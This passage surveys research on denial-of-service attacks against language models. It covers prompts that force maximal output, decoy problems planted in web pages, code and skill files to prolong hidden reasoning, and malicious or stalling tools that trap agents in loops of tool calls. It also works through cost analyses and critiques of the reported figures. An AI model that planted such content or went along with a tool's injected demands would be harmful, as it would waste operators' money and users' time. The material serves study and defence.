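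Some models refused these requests, but inconsistently. GPT-5 refused 73% of requests to list every item in a vast category, and Claude Sonnet refused 88%. When the request gave an explicit target, GPT-5 refused only 10% and Claude Sonnet 28%. Several models, including GPT-5, sometimes declined a request and then wrote almost to the length limit.

Dong and colleagues had also tried asking for longer output, with little success. With the lower cap, Samantha's answers to those requests averaged 82 tokens, about a third of the model's normal length. Models have changed since then, but the wording probably matters too. A request for a list with a stated number of items defines when the output is complete, which a general instruction to write more doesn't do.

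Whether such requests count as sponge attacks is debatable. They may not under the definition that Gu and colleagues use, because a request for thousands of items is visibly large. An honest customer might also send the same request. A company that pays for its visitors' tokens faces the same bill whether or not the request counts as an attack.

Feiglin and colleagues then added to each request a sentence asking for a concise, precise answer. This shortened the answers to most kinds of test request. It worked well on role-play and requests for endless text, but poorly on requests for material that takes many tokens to write. GPT-5 still produced long outputs. They also measured how the instruction affected answers to legitimate requests, using a language model to grade the answers.

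| Model | Average honest answer, before → after | Fully answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 tokens | 93% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 tokens | 90% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 tokens | 93% → 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 tokens | 78% → 33% |

GPT-5's answers got no worse, but its token use fell by the smallest percentage. The other three models gave fewer full answers. Most of those they lost became partial answers, mainly because they lacked detail, according to Feiglin and colleagues. Less detail might be acceptable for a shop's help desk, but less so for a service whose customers pay for thorough answers.

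The instruction can also make the amplification factor look worse. Before Feiglin and colleagues added it, a request that filled the cap on Gemini produced 7.7 times as many tokens as the average answer to an honest request. If a request still filled the cap afterwards, the ratio would rise to 98 because honest requests would get much shorter, cheaper answers, although the attack would cost no more than before.

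### Searching with queries alone

Researchers have also automated the search for prompts that produce long answers, without access to the model's parameters. In *Crabs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used one language model to expand a simple question into many detailed sub-questions for another model to answer. Their attack, AutoDoS, made GPT-4o-mini write to its output limit of 16,384 tokens, and two small open models write to their limits of 8,192 tokens each. Newer models have since replaced all three.

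The paper's headline figure is a 250-fold increase in latency, but outputs were only about 20 times as long as normal. The latency figure comes from a simulated server. An attack request took 147 seconds on Ministral, one of the open models, and 148 seconds on a Llama model. Latency rose about 251-fold on Ministral and 104-fold on Llama because an ordinary request took 0.59 seconds on Ministral and 1.43 seconds on Llama.

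*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two attackers that can query a model and know how it splits text into tokens. EOGen uses an evolutionary search to find prompts of three to seven tokens that lead to long outputs. RL-GOAL trains a small network, by trial and error, to write longer prompts for the same purpose. The experiments covered only small, older open models and allowed outputs of up to four times the context window, the amount of text a model can nominally handle at once.

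The severity score is the output length divided by the context window, so it depends on the model's design and not on how long its answers normally are. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, EOGen scored 1.39 and ordinary instructions scored 0.27, so EOGen's output was about five times as long as normal. The search contributed less on the other two models. EOGen scored 0.47 on LLaMA-2-7B, where short strings of random words scored 0.42, and 0.49 on DeepSeek-Coder, where the random words scored 0.50.

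RL-GOAL was more effective. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, it raised Phi-3-mini's average output from 2,687 tokens to 11,061, and 46% of attempts reached the cap. It raised the average output of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 369 tokens to 2,055, a factor of 5.6, and that of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by the same factor. Manu and colleagues call the chat model "comparatively robust" because it scored only 0.50 and never reached the cap, but it scored lower than the smaller model's 2.04 because its answers were shorter to begin with.

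### The Chatter attack

Miao and colleagues' Chatter attack targets reasoning models and mostly adds reasoning tokens. A 20-token prefix on an ordinary question leads the model to start by doubting its approach and then keep reconsidering it. One version of the attack needs full access to the model, while another works through queries.

Miao and colleagues connect this to the stopping probability with a lower bound. Let π be the probability that the model opens with the intended phrase of M tokens, and let R be the number of tokens left under the cap after it. If the end-of-sequence token's probability never exceeds q after that phrase, then

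expected length ≥ π · (M + (1 − (1 − q)^R) ÷ q)

The bracket contains the same capped average as before. The claim that the attack keeps q small is the weaker part of the argument, because it assumes that the model is less likely to stop when it attends more to its opening doubts. The experiments give this some support. On one test, outputs averaged 8,088 tokens when the attack optimised only the opening phrase, and 13,346 when it also increased the model's uncertainty and its attention to that phrase.

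That test used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K set and a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The model normally used 424 tokens on these problems, so the attack multiplied output by 31.5, the paper's headline figure. Other models were much less affected. On the same problems, the factor was 7.8 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 3.3 for the larger reasoning model QwQ-32b. The query-only version multiplied the small DeepSeek model's output by 18.5. The full-access attack cut that model's accuracy from 99% to 70%, mainly because many responses reached the cap before giving a final answer.

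Prefixes developed on small models had less effect on commercial ones. They lengthened DeepSeek-R1-0528's GSM8K responses by 24%, though the confidence intervals overlapped, and slightly more than doubled those of OpenAI's o3. Miao and colleagues achieved a larger increase by running the query-only attack directly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its GSM8K responses grew from 240 tokens to 2,860, a factor of 11.9.

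The factor on harder tasks was between 2.6 and 3.2, but those attacks cost more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets computing tasks in a command line, the average rose from 5,980 tokens to 15,316. This was the smallest factor of the four tasks but the largest increase, at 9,336 extra tokens compared with 2,620 on the maths problems. An operator who pays by the token would therefore lose over three times as much to the attack on Terminal-Bench as to the one on the maths problems.

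### Text in retrieved documents and training data

An attacker can also put text that lengthens the output into a document that a model retrieves, because the probability of the end-of-sequence token depends on the whole context, whoever supplied it. Miao and colleagues name documents and code repositories as possible places for such text. Their experiments and those on LoopLLM attach attack text to legitimate requests. This is similar, but a planted passage has to be retrieved first and then appears among other material.

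That material can change the result in either direction. When Manu and colleagues attached EOGen's prompts to ordinary instructions, the factor on Phi-3-mini fell from about 5 to 2.7. On the other two models it rose from about 2 to 2.5. An attack's success as a direct request therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would work in a retrieved document.

Someone who controls part of a model's training data can add examples that make the model less likely to end its answers. Feiglin and colleagues note that ordinary users don't have this level of control.

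### How much of the factor comes from the cap

The largest factor by which an attack could have lengthened responses in an experiment is the output cap divided by the average length of responses to ordinary requests. Comparing this maximum with the measured factor shows whether the cap or the attack was the main limit on the result.

| Attack and model | Cap | Honest average | Attack average | Factor | Highest possible factor |
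|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio, Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Engorgio, Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| LoopLLM, Llama 2 13B | 8,192 | 298 | 7,439 | 25 | 27 |
| LoopLLM, DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 341 | 927 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| RL-GOAL, Phi-3-mini | 16,384 | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RL-GOAL, Llama 2 13B chat | 16,384 | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 | 44 |
| Chatter, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 16,384 | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 39 |
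| Chatter, gpt-oss-20b | 16,384 | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 65 |
| Chatter, QwQ-32b | 16,384 | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 | 17 |

In the first three rows, the factor is within about 10% of its ceiling, so it depends mostly on the cap the experimenters chose and how long the model's normal answers are. If Miao and colleagues had used a cap of 4,096 tokens, their factor would have been at most 9.7 instead of 31.5. The factors for gpt-oss-20b, QwQ-32b and the Llama 2 chat model are far below the ceiling, so they are a better measure of the attack itself, and a higher cap would probably have changed them much less.

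The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. In BenchOverflow, GPT-5's answers to ordinary requests averaged 1,933 tokens, probably because the count included its reasoning, and Claude Sonnet's averaged 310. If a request made both models reach the 5,000-token cap, GPT-5's output would be 2.6 times its usual average and Claude Sonnet's would be 16 times its own, although both would have generated the same number of tokens.

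None of these experiments used a cap above 16,384 tokens, and none tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The most recent model tested was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemini 4's million-token limit would allow an answer 2,000 times as long as a 500-token one, but to come close, an attack would have to keep the chance of stopping at each token below about one in a million. At one in 50,000, the average answer would be only 50,000 tokens long. A repetition loop might run much longer, since its chance of stopping can fall as the loop continues, but the LoopLLM experiments stopped at 8,192 tokens.

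## Requests that make a model reason for too long

A reasoning model starts its answer only after it generates a marker that ends its reasoning. The length of the reasoning therefore depends on the model's own output, up to any cap, just as the length of an answer depends on when the model generates the end-of-sequence token. An attacker can prolong the reasoning instead of the answer, which is harder to notice than a request for thousands of list items because the prompt can be a single sentence and the answer a single word. The extra tokens then appear only on the bill.

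Long reasoning is not suspicious in itself, because a short, legitimate question can require a lot of it. Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, are about 120 tokens long. The ten models that Liu and colleagues tested generated an average of 11,926 tokens per problem.

Models also reason too long when nobody is attacking them, and an attacker can exploit this existing tendency. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which models produced long, repetitive reasoning about 2 + 3. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites other researchers' findings that a missing premise can prolong unproductive reasoning and that longer reasoning can make answers less accurate.

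### Streams of hard questions

The simplest attack is to send one hard question after another from a flat-rate subscription or through a company's public chatbot. At the illustrative prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, an average AIME problem costs about $0.30, and 67 of them use up a $20 monthly fee. The attacker can take the questions from a textbook, so the attack costs nothing to develop. Gu and colleagues' definition excludes naturally hard problems, and a student preparing for the contest might send the same questions.

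The problems that people find hardest do not always lead to the longest reasoning. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of problem on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 8,923 reasoning tokens, while Sudoku puzzles averaged 21,080. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when they can check each small step, because a failed check sends them back to try something else.

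An attacker can also have a model write the questions. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for puzzles that would keep another model reasoning. Qwen3-8B had no special training, and its own reasoning was switched off. The ten models still generated an average of 13,904 tokens in response to its puzzles, more than for the AIME problems. A more elaborate attack has to exceed that average to be worth its development cost.

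### The design of ReasoningBomb

In ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues try to do better by training the model that writes the puzzles. They argue that a practical attack needs three properties: short prompts that lead to very long responses, text that looks natural, and a search method that doesn't slow down as the responses get longer.

They argue for short prompts based on the ratio of output to input. If an attack always reaches an output cap of C tokens, the ratio for a prompt of L_in tokens is C ÷ L_in. If the server lets the model fill a context window of K tokens, the ratio is K ÷ L_in − 1. Both ratios rise as the prompt gets shorter. But a higher ratio doesn't mean a higher cost for the provider, since under a fixed cap a shorter prompt makes the request slightly cheaper to serve. A subscriber whose plan counts requests saves nothing by sending fewer tokens.

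Attackers have a statistical reason to use natural text, because the more their prompts and the resulting responses differ from legitimate ones, the fewer mistakes the best possible detector makes. Strange wording and repetitive responses can both reveal an attack. Natural text matters only if the provider runs a detector. In the experiment, the prompts were natural enough that the detectors flagged fewer than 2% of them.

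The search method matters because prompts take longer to test on the victim model as they get better at prolonging its reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested seven increasingly strong prompts on a server with eight graphics processors. The time per prompt rose from 23 to 191 seconds, and the seven took ten minutes in total. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which concerns robots that read text in their surroundings, describes the same difficulty. Its search ranked candidates by the first 32 tokens of output and ran only the most promising ones in full.

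Liu and colleagues' length-predicting network reads the internal state of an open model, which processes each prompt only once and never generates a response. They trained the network on about 1,000 puzzles that they had already run in full. On new puzzles, its estimates were rough, with a correlation of 0.56 with the actual lengths, and it picked the longer-running of two prompts 71% of the time. That was accurate enough for training, which only has to favour the better prompts in each group. The predictions were about as accurate for a second open model, which suggests that an attacker can learn something about models whose internals are hidden.

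The reported time of 0.2 milliseconds per prediction probably covers only the small network, because just reading the open model's 32 billion parameters from memory would take several milliseconds on that hardware. Even so, processing a prompt once is far faster than waiting minutes for a response.

The puzzle writer was again Qwen3-8B. Its training rewarded prompts that were predicted to cause long reasoning, and gave no reward to prompts over the length limit. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing, which kept the prompts readable. The model also needed a reward for variety, because otherwise it wrote almost the same puzzle every time. A provider could more easily recognise a repeated puzzle, or save some of the cost by caching it.

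### Results on ten models

Liu and colleagues trained three versions, with prompt limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The 256-token version produced the longest responses. The table compares it with AIME problems and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which are not reasoning models, are included for comparison.

| Model | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | ReasoningBomb | ReasoningBomb ÷ AIME |
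|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 | 1.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 | 1.2 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 30,924 | 1.7 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 4,464 | 23,191 | 28,537 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,328 | 17,104 | 22,597 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 | 3.1 |
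| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 | 1.6 |

The headline factor of six to seven compares the attack with the average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions that language models tend to get wrong. Responses to the 256-token version of the attack were 16 times as long as those to SimpleQA and 4.4 times as long as those to SimpleBench, but 1.6 times as long as those to AIME problems and 1.35 times as long as those to the untrained model's puzzles. If honest comparison requests should come from the same category of task, as Gu and colleagues recommend, the lower figures are fairer. Most of the extra work came from giving the model a puzzle at all, and the training made responses about a third longer.

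The gain from training was even smaller on GPT-5, where the untrained model's puzzles already drew 6,400 tokens. The figures for the three commercial models are less certain than the others because Liu and colleagues sent them only 15 of the 150 attack prompts, to avoid burdening the services. On Claude, they counted only 6,933 of the 24,701 tokens as reasoning, so much of the increase may have been in the visible answer.

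The output-to-input ratio of 286.7 comes from the 128-token version, whose prompts averaged just under 60 tokens and whose responses averaged 17,096. SimpleQA questions have a ratio of 36 and AIME problems 97. The 256-token version has a ratio of only 104 because its prompts were three times as long, but it made the models generate more tokens, so a provider would lose more money to it.

### Decoy problems in public content

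In OverThink, the attacker reaches the model through content that an application might retrieve, such as a web page, and never sends the victim a request. Kumar and colleagues placed a decoy problem in such content and framed it as something the model should solve while answering. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model reads the page and works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning before it answers.

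The attacker tries to keep the answer correct so that the user has no reason to complain. Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor that checks only answer quality may miss such an attack. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's o1 answered every question correctly with and without the decoy, but used 46 times as many reasoning tokens with it. The increase was much smaller on FreshQA, which supplies whole Wikipedia articles, and on a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning. The costs in the table use the illustrative prices.

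| Test on o1 | Reasoning tokens | Factor | Cost per request | Factor | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 → 7,440 | 46 | $0.006 → $0.189 | 34 | $0.18 |
| FreshQA | 570 → 7,150 | 13 | $0.052 → $0.219 | 4.2 | $0.17 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 → 7,710 | 6 | $0.040 → $0.202 | 5.1 | $0.16 |

The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 reasoning tokens regardless of the question. Reasoning rose 46-fold on SQuAD mainly because o1 needed little reasoning for those questions without the decoy. On FreshQA, the operator was already paying for about 7,300 input tokens per question, so a 13-fold rise in reasoning only quadrupled the bill. At $0.18 per reading, the attacker in the earlier example would need about 2,700 readings, instead of nearly 800, for the added charges to match a $500 development cost.

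The other eight models also used at least 13 times as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD. Accuracy was less stable on the harder tests. When the decoy was added, the share of murder mysteries solved fell from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 and rose from 58% to 66% for Gemini 2.5. The full test had only 150 stories across three tasks, so changes of this size may be mostly due to chance.

These figures come from a general decoy that an attacker could paste into any page. Kumar and colleagues also fitted decoys to the surrounding text, which takes more effort but makes them harder to remove without losing information the model needs. After automated optimisation, the fitted decoys raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA from roughly 600 tokens to 15,500, with no loss of accuracy.

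An attacker can develop a decoy without access to the victim's model, but its effect depends on which model is used to develop it. Decoys optimised on o1 raised DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than those optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys optimised on the smaller o1-mini raised o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold, compared with 18-fold for those optimised on o1 itself.

Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in project documentation, code and skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task), and found that the effect on reasoning varied widely between coding agents. Reasoning rose by 10 to 13 times in OpenCode, about four times in OpenAI's Codex, and between 1.1 and 2.8 times in Claude Code. They conclude that Claude Code is the most robust of the three, but the reasoning count leaves out some of the cost. With a planted skill file, Claude Code's other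 output more than quadrupled, from 2,495 tokens to 10,545. Agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoy instead of reasoning about it, and the operator also pays for those tokens. All the agents still passed every test of the finished work.

OverThink and ReasoningBomb each did worse in the other's experiments. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb against o1, reasoning rose by less than a fifth. Liu and colleagues sent OverThink's general decoys to their ten models and got an average of 7,928 tokens, less than half of ReasoningBomb's average. Among those models, DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 1,067 tokens on the decoys, but GPT-5 averaged 11,301, far more than it did on ReasoningBomb's puzzles. An operator can't assume that a model that resists one of these attacks will resist the other.

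### Extra work inside the question

A model may ignore a decoy if it recognises that the decoy is irrelevant to the question. *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed OverThink decoy lengthened the responses of OpenAI's o3 to programming problems only from 757 tokens to 787. The decoy had a larger effect on other models. QwQ-32B's output tripled on a harder programming test, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 15%, a drop that users would soon notice.

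ExtendAttack disguises parts of the question, so the model has to decode them before it can understand the task. This raised o3's responses to the same programming problems to 1,928 tokens, about 2.5 times the normal length, with no loss of accuracy. On AIME problems, responses grew to between 1.2 and 1.5 times the normal length. The disguised text looks odd to anyone who reads it. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) instead makes the question's logic inconsistent or ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues argue that the resulting text is visibly mangled and that a consistency check could catch it.

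### Searching by output length alone

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops prompts that draw long responses from commercial models, by observing only the length of each response. An attacker can't change text gradually, since replacing one word may change the response completely. ThinkTrap therefore represents a 20-token prompt as a short list of numbers, which can be adjusted gradually. An evolutionary search adjusts the numbers, converts them back into the nearest text and sends it to the model. It keeps the versions that produce the longest output.

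The search should slow down as it finds prompts that produce longer responses, but a cap of 4,096 tokens limited the cost of each test. On four of the eight models, ThinkTrap found a prompt that reached the cap after using 10,000 tokens, for as little as $0.02 on DeepSeek-R1. The other models took up to 100,000 tokens, which cost $0.44 on the OpenAI model. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers fewer than three full-length responses, so the search can't have needed many long tests to succeed. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, each successful test would cost about eight times as much.

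The prompts usually had to be developed separately for each model. Those made for one small DeepSeek model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models. They worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 examples, which suggests that the weakness came from that stage of training. ThinkTrap doesn't depend on reasoning, since it also produced long outputs from Llama 3.2, which has no separate reasoning phase.

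### Reasoning effort and newer models

Many providers now let a caller choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. This setting affects how long the model reasons but, unlike an output cap, doesn't stop it at a fixed number of tokens. Kumar and colleagues tested OverThink on o1 at each of its three effort levels.

| Effort | Reasoning tokens without attack | With attack | Factor | Extra tokens |
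|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3 | 4,590 |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7 | 6,560 |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6 | 9,370 |

Choosing low effort instead of high halved the number of extra tokens, which roughly halved the operator's loss. But with the decoy, o1 at low effort still used six times as many reasoning tokens as it used at high effort without the decoy. The decoy multiplied token use most at low effort, because ordinary requests used so few tokens at that setting.

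Newer models have more such settings, but there is less evidence about how they respond to attacks. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium effort, and it used 6,783 tokens, the fewest of any reasoning model they tested. It also used the fewest tokens of those models on AIME problems, so it may just reason more concisely. They didn't vary the setting, so they can't separate its effect from that of the model's training.

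Kumar and colleagues conclude that models have become more vulnerable with each generation. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. The OpenAI figures match those for FreshQA, but their other results are less consistent. On SQuAD, reasoning token use under attack fell with each OpenAI release they tested, from 7,440 for o1 to 4,900 for o3-mini, 3,310 for o4-mini and 2,940 for GPT-5. Even on FreshQA, o1, the oldest of the four, used the most tokens. The evidence for growing vulnerability is stronger for Anthropic's models, but it comes from a single comparison.

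Some research on overthinking aims to make models reason more concisely or stop once further reasoning is unlikely to help. These methods could reduce what an attack costs the victim if they shorten reasoning about decoys as well as ordinary questions. They could also raise the amplification factor, as the low reasoning-effort setting did on o1.

An application can also set the effort level automatically, based on how hard a request looks. Kumar and colleagues warn that planted content could then raise the setting, and suggest estimating the effort from the user's question alone. That would keep a poisoned web page from affecting the setting, but it wouldn't help when the attacker asks the question.

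## Agents kept in loops of tool calls

An output cap limits each response separately, but an agent's run consists of many responses. Each time the model calls a tool, the program running the agent sends the result back in a new request with its own cap, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. An attacker who can delay that answer can make the agent produce many times the capped amount of output without any single response exceeding the cap.

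### Output and input over a whole run

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how much output an attack can force from a single response and from an agent that takes many turns. If each response is capped at M tokens, a single-response attack can produce at most M tokens, while an agent that takes n turns can produce up to n·M. The paper's cap of 16,384 tokens allows 98,304 tokens over six turns and nearly 3.3 million over 200.

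A run rarely gets near that limit when n is large, because the transcript also has to fit in the model's context window, unless the program shortens or discards older parts. But a long run can be expensive even if every response is short, since the model rereads the transcript at each step. Let c be the number of tokens in the context at the start, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let a be the number that each step adds, counting both the model's output and the tool's reply. The first step reads c tokens, the second c + a, and so on, which gives a total of

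input = n·c + a·n(n − 1) ÷ 2

With c = 10,000 and a = 1,700, a 5-step run uses 67,000 input tokens and a 200-step run uses 35.83 million. The longer run has 40 times as many steps but uses about 535 times as much input. The second term, which grows with the square of the number of steps, accounts for 94% of the longer run's total.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) treats this growth as a security problem. A tool's reply that stays in the context adds to the bill at every later step, so an untrusted tool can affect spending long after the agent has called it. Limiting how much of each reply enters the context would limit that spending. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of a toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The maintainers closed the report, saying that the application running the agent should set such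 limits.

### How caching reduces the bill

Each step's input begins with the text of the previous step, so a provider can charge its cached rate for everything except the newest tokens. The table uses Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, which are $8 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. It leaves out output costs and any surcharge for storing the cache.

| Tokens added per step | Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
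|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 5 | 67,000 | $0.54 | $0.14 |
| 1,700 | 200 | 35,830,000 | $286.64 | $9.88 |
| 100 | 5 | 51,000 | $0.41 | $0.09 |
| 100 | 200 | 3,990,000 | $31.92 | $1.03 |

With 1,700 tokens added per step, caching cuts the cost of the 200-step run by 97%. The long run then costs 68 times as much as the short one, instead of 535 times. The ratio is still above 40 because the number of cached tokens grows with the square of the number of steps, and these tokens account for 72% of the $9.88 cost. If each step adds only 100 tokens, as a brief status message might, the long run costs 78 times as much as the short one without caching and 11 times as much with it.

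Providers usually discard cached text after a period of disuse, which ends the discount. If an agent waits a long time between steps, its operator may have to pay full price for the whole transcript again.

### How an agent stops

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to end an agent's run. Some programs ask the model whether the task is complete. Others treat a response without a tool call as the final answer. A few use an outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues argue that most deployed agents rely on the first two, which leave the decision to a model that is also reading tool results, web pages and other material from outsiders. Agents can get stuck in loops without an attacker, but an attacker can make this more likely by influencing what the model reads.

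### A tool that requests more steps

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attacker controls a tool that the agent uses for an ordinary task. The tool requests several more calls, each containing a long text that the model has to write, before it returns the correct result. The agent can still finish the task, whereas earlier attacks that trapped agents in repetitive actions often made the task fail.

The attacker doesn't need to see or change the model, the agent's program or the user's request. The attack has no effect until the agent chooses the tool for a legitimate reason. Zhou and colleagues tested it on six models, using 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), both collections of tool-use tasks. A run under attack involved about six tool calls. The table shows the average output per query on BFCL and how often the agent completed the task. The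 last column counts only runs in which the attack also worked as intended.

| Model | Normal output | Output under attack | Factor | Tasks completed normally | Attack worked and task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
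| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

The paper's headline factor of 658 comes from Mistral Large, which wrote the fewest tokens under attack but normally used only 87, enough for a short tool call and a brief answer. Seed-32B wrote over 30,000 more tokens than Mistral Large under attack, but its factor was 95. On ToolBench, the factors ranged from 66 to 483.

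These totals are between 3.5 and 5.5 times the output cap of 16,384 tokens, which is the most a single-response attack could have produced. The extra turns account for that part of the overall factor, and the rest comes from the gap between the cap and the very short normal outputs.

The operator's bill would also rise by less than 658-fold, because Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens, and the operator pays for input even in a normal run. Suppose the starting context is 1,000 tokens and the 57,255 output tokens are evenly divided among six calls. The model rereads its earlier output at each step, which adds about 200,000 input tokens over the run. At the illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, without caching, the query costs about $2.47, roughly 200 times the $0.012 for a normal one. About 200 such queries would match the $500 development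 cost in the earlier example.

Much of the effect came from the attack's basic design. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to refine the tool's text, but a version they wrote by hand already drew between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens per query. The search mainly made the attack more reliable. On ToolBench, for instance, it raised the success rate against Qwen3-32B from 51% to 81%.

They also describe task success as remaining high, which is more accurate for some models than others. For Llama 3.3 70B on ToolBench, the attack and the task both succeeded in the same run 96.2% of the time, compared with a normal task completion rate of 98.1%. For Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL, the gap was 19 percentage points. Some runs may have completed the task without the attack taking effect, so the gap doesn't show how many more tasks failed.

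An attacker could plausibly get the access this attack needs, since many agents use tools written by strangers, but would first have to persuade someone to install the malicious tool or take over one already in use. The tests were also simpler than most real work, with an emulator, tools that returned made-up results, and tasks that needed only one tool. An agent with several suitable tools might switch to another after the first few requests for more input. At 50 tokens per second, writing 57,255 tokens would take about 19 minutes. A user waiting for a currency conversion would notice that delay, but it might go unnoticed in an unattended overnight job.

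### A stopping condition that stays unmet

An agent can also get stuck when all its tools work properly and return accurate results. If a user asks it to wait for an operation that never finishes, the agent may keep checking until it reaches a limit. OverServe, the attack on flat-rate business software, is designed to create this situation.

The attacker must be a customer with permission to add a third-party tool, and the tool must pass the software company's review. The tool accurately reports whether a background operation has finished. The attacker gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the operation has finished before stopping. Other users' changes can keep the operation from finishing, so the agent may keep checking long after it has completed the task.

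Yu and colleagues tested which parts of this arrangement were necessary, using Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 40 model turns. The agent had to create a chat channel and post a message in it. The table gives the median number of calls.

| Condition | All tool calls | Status checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, status tool available | 4 | 0 |
| Request for confirmation, no status tool | 7 | 0 |
| Both, with no new updates | 5 | 1 |
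| Both, with ten updates and then none | 37 | 33 |
| Both, with continuous updates | 40 | 36 |
| Continuous updates, but the tool checks only those present at the first query | 22 | 18 |

Neither the tool nor the request had much effect alone. Together, they added only one call when the operation had already finished, but with continuous updates the agent used all 40 turns.

The attack therefore depends on how the software behaves, which the attacker doesn't control in Yu and colleagues' scenario. In this experiment, a new update arrived every three seconds but the software took four seconds to process each one, so the backlog kept growing by about one update every 12 seconds. In many of the other experiments, the software simply reported the operation as unfinished. A real service might catch up quickly enough to end the loop, although just ten updates caused 37 calls in this experiment.

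The last row of the table points to a partial remedy. When the tool checked only the updates that existed at the first query, the condition could eventually be met. The agent then stopped by itself after 22 calls, still more than four times the number it needed when there were no updates.

### How far OverServe's results depend on the task

Yu and colleagues tested four models on selected tasks from several benchmarks. The table shows the use of tools or application requests before and during the attack.

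| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Nemotron-3-Super | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, tool calls | 5 → 200 | 5 → 200 | 6 → 201 | 5 → 26 |
| WorkBench, tool calls | 2 → 120 | 2 → 16 | 2 → 120 | 2 → 17 |
| Toolathlon-GYM, tool calls | 30 → 44 | 29 → 40 | 40 → 65.5 | 28 → 48.5 |
| AppWorld, API requests | 23 → 213 | 26 → 559.5 | 68 → 1,478.5 | 29 → 2,722.5 |

The 40-fold rise to 200 calls reflects the experiment's limit of 200 steps. On WorkBench, the limit was 120 steps, and two models reached it. Toolathlon-GYM tasks normally took about 30 to 40 calls and had a limit of 40 model turns, so the increase never exceeded 1.7-fold.

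Sonnet 5 usually stopped checking before the limit on business tasks, but it had the largest factor on AppWorld, 93.88. That figure counts requests to applications, not model calls. The agent could interact with its environment at most 60 times per run, so 2,722.5 requests means an average of at least 45 per interaction. It probably wrote code that sent many requests at once. These requests put a load on the software company's own systems, but they don't each use model tokens, so the token bill may have risen by much less than 94-fold.

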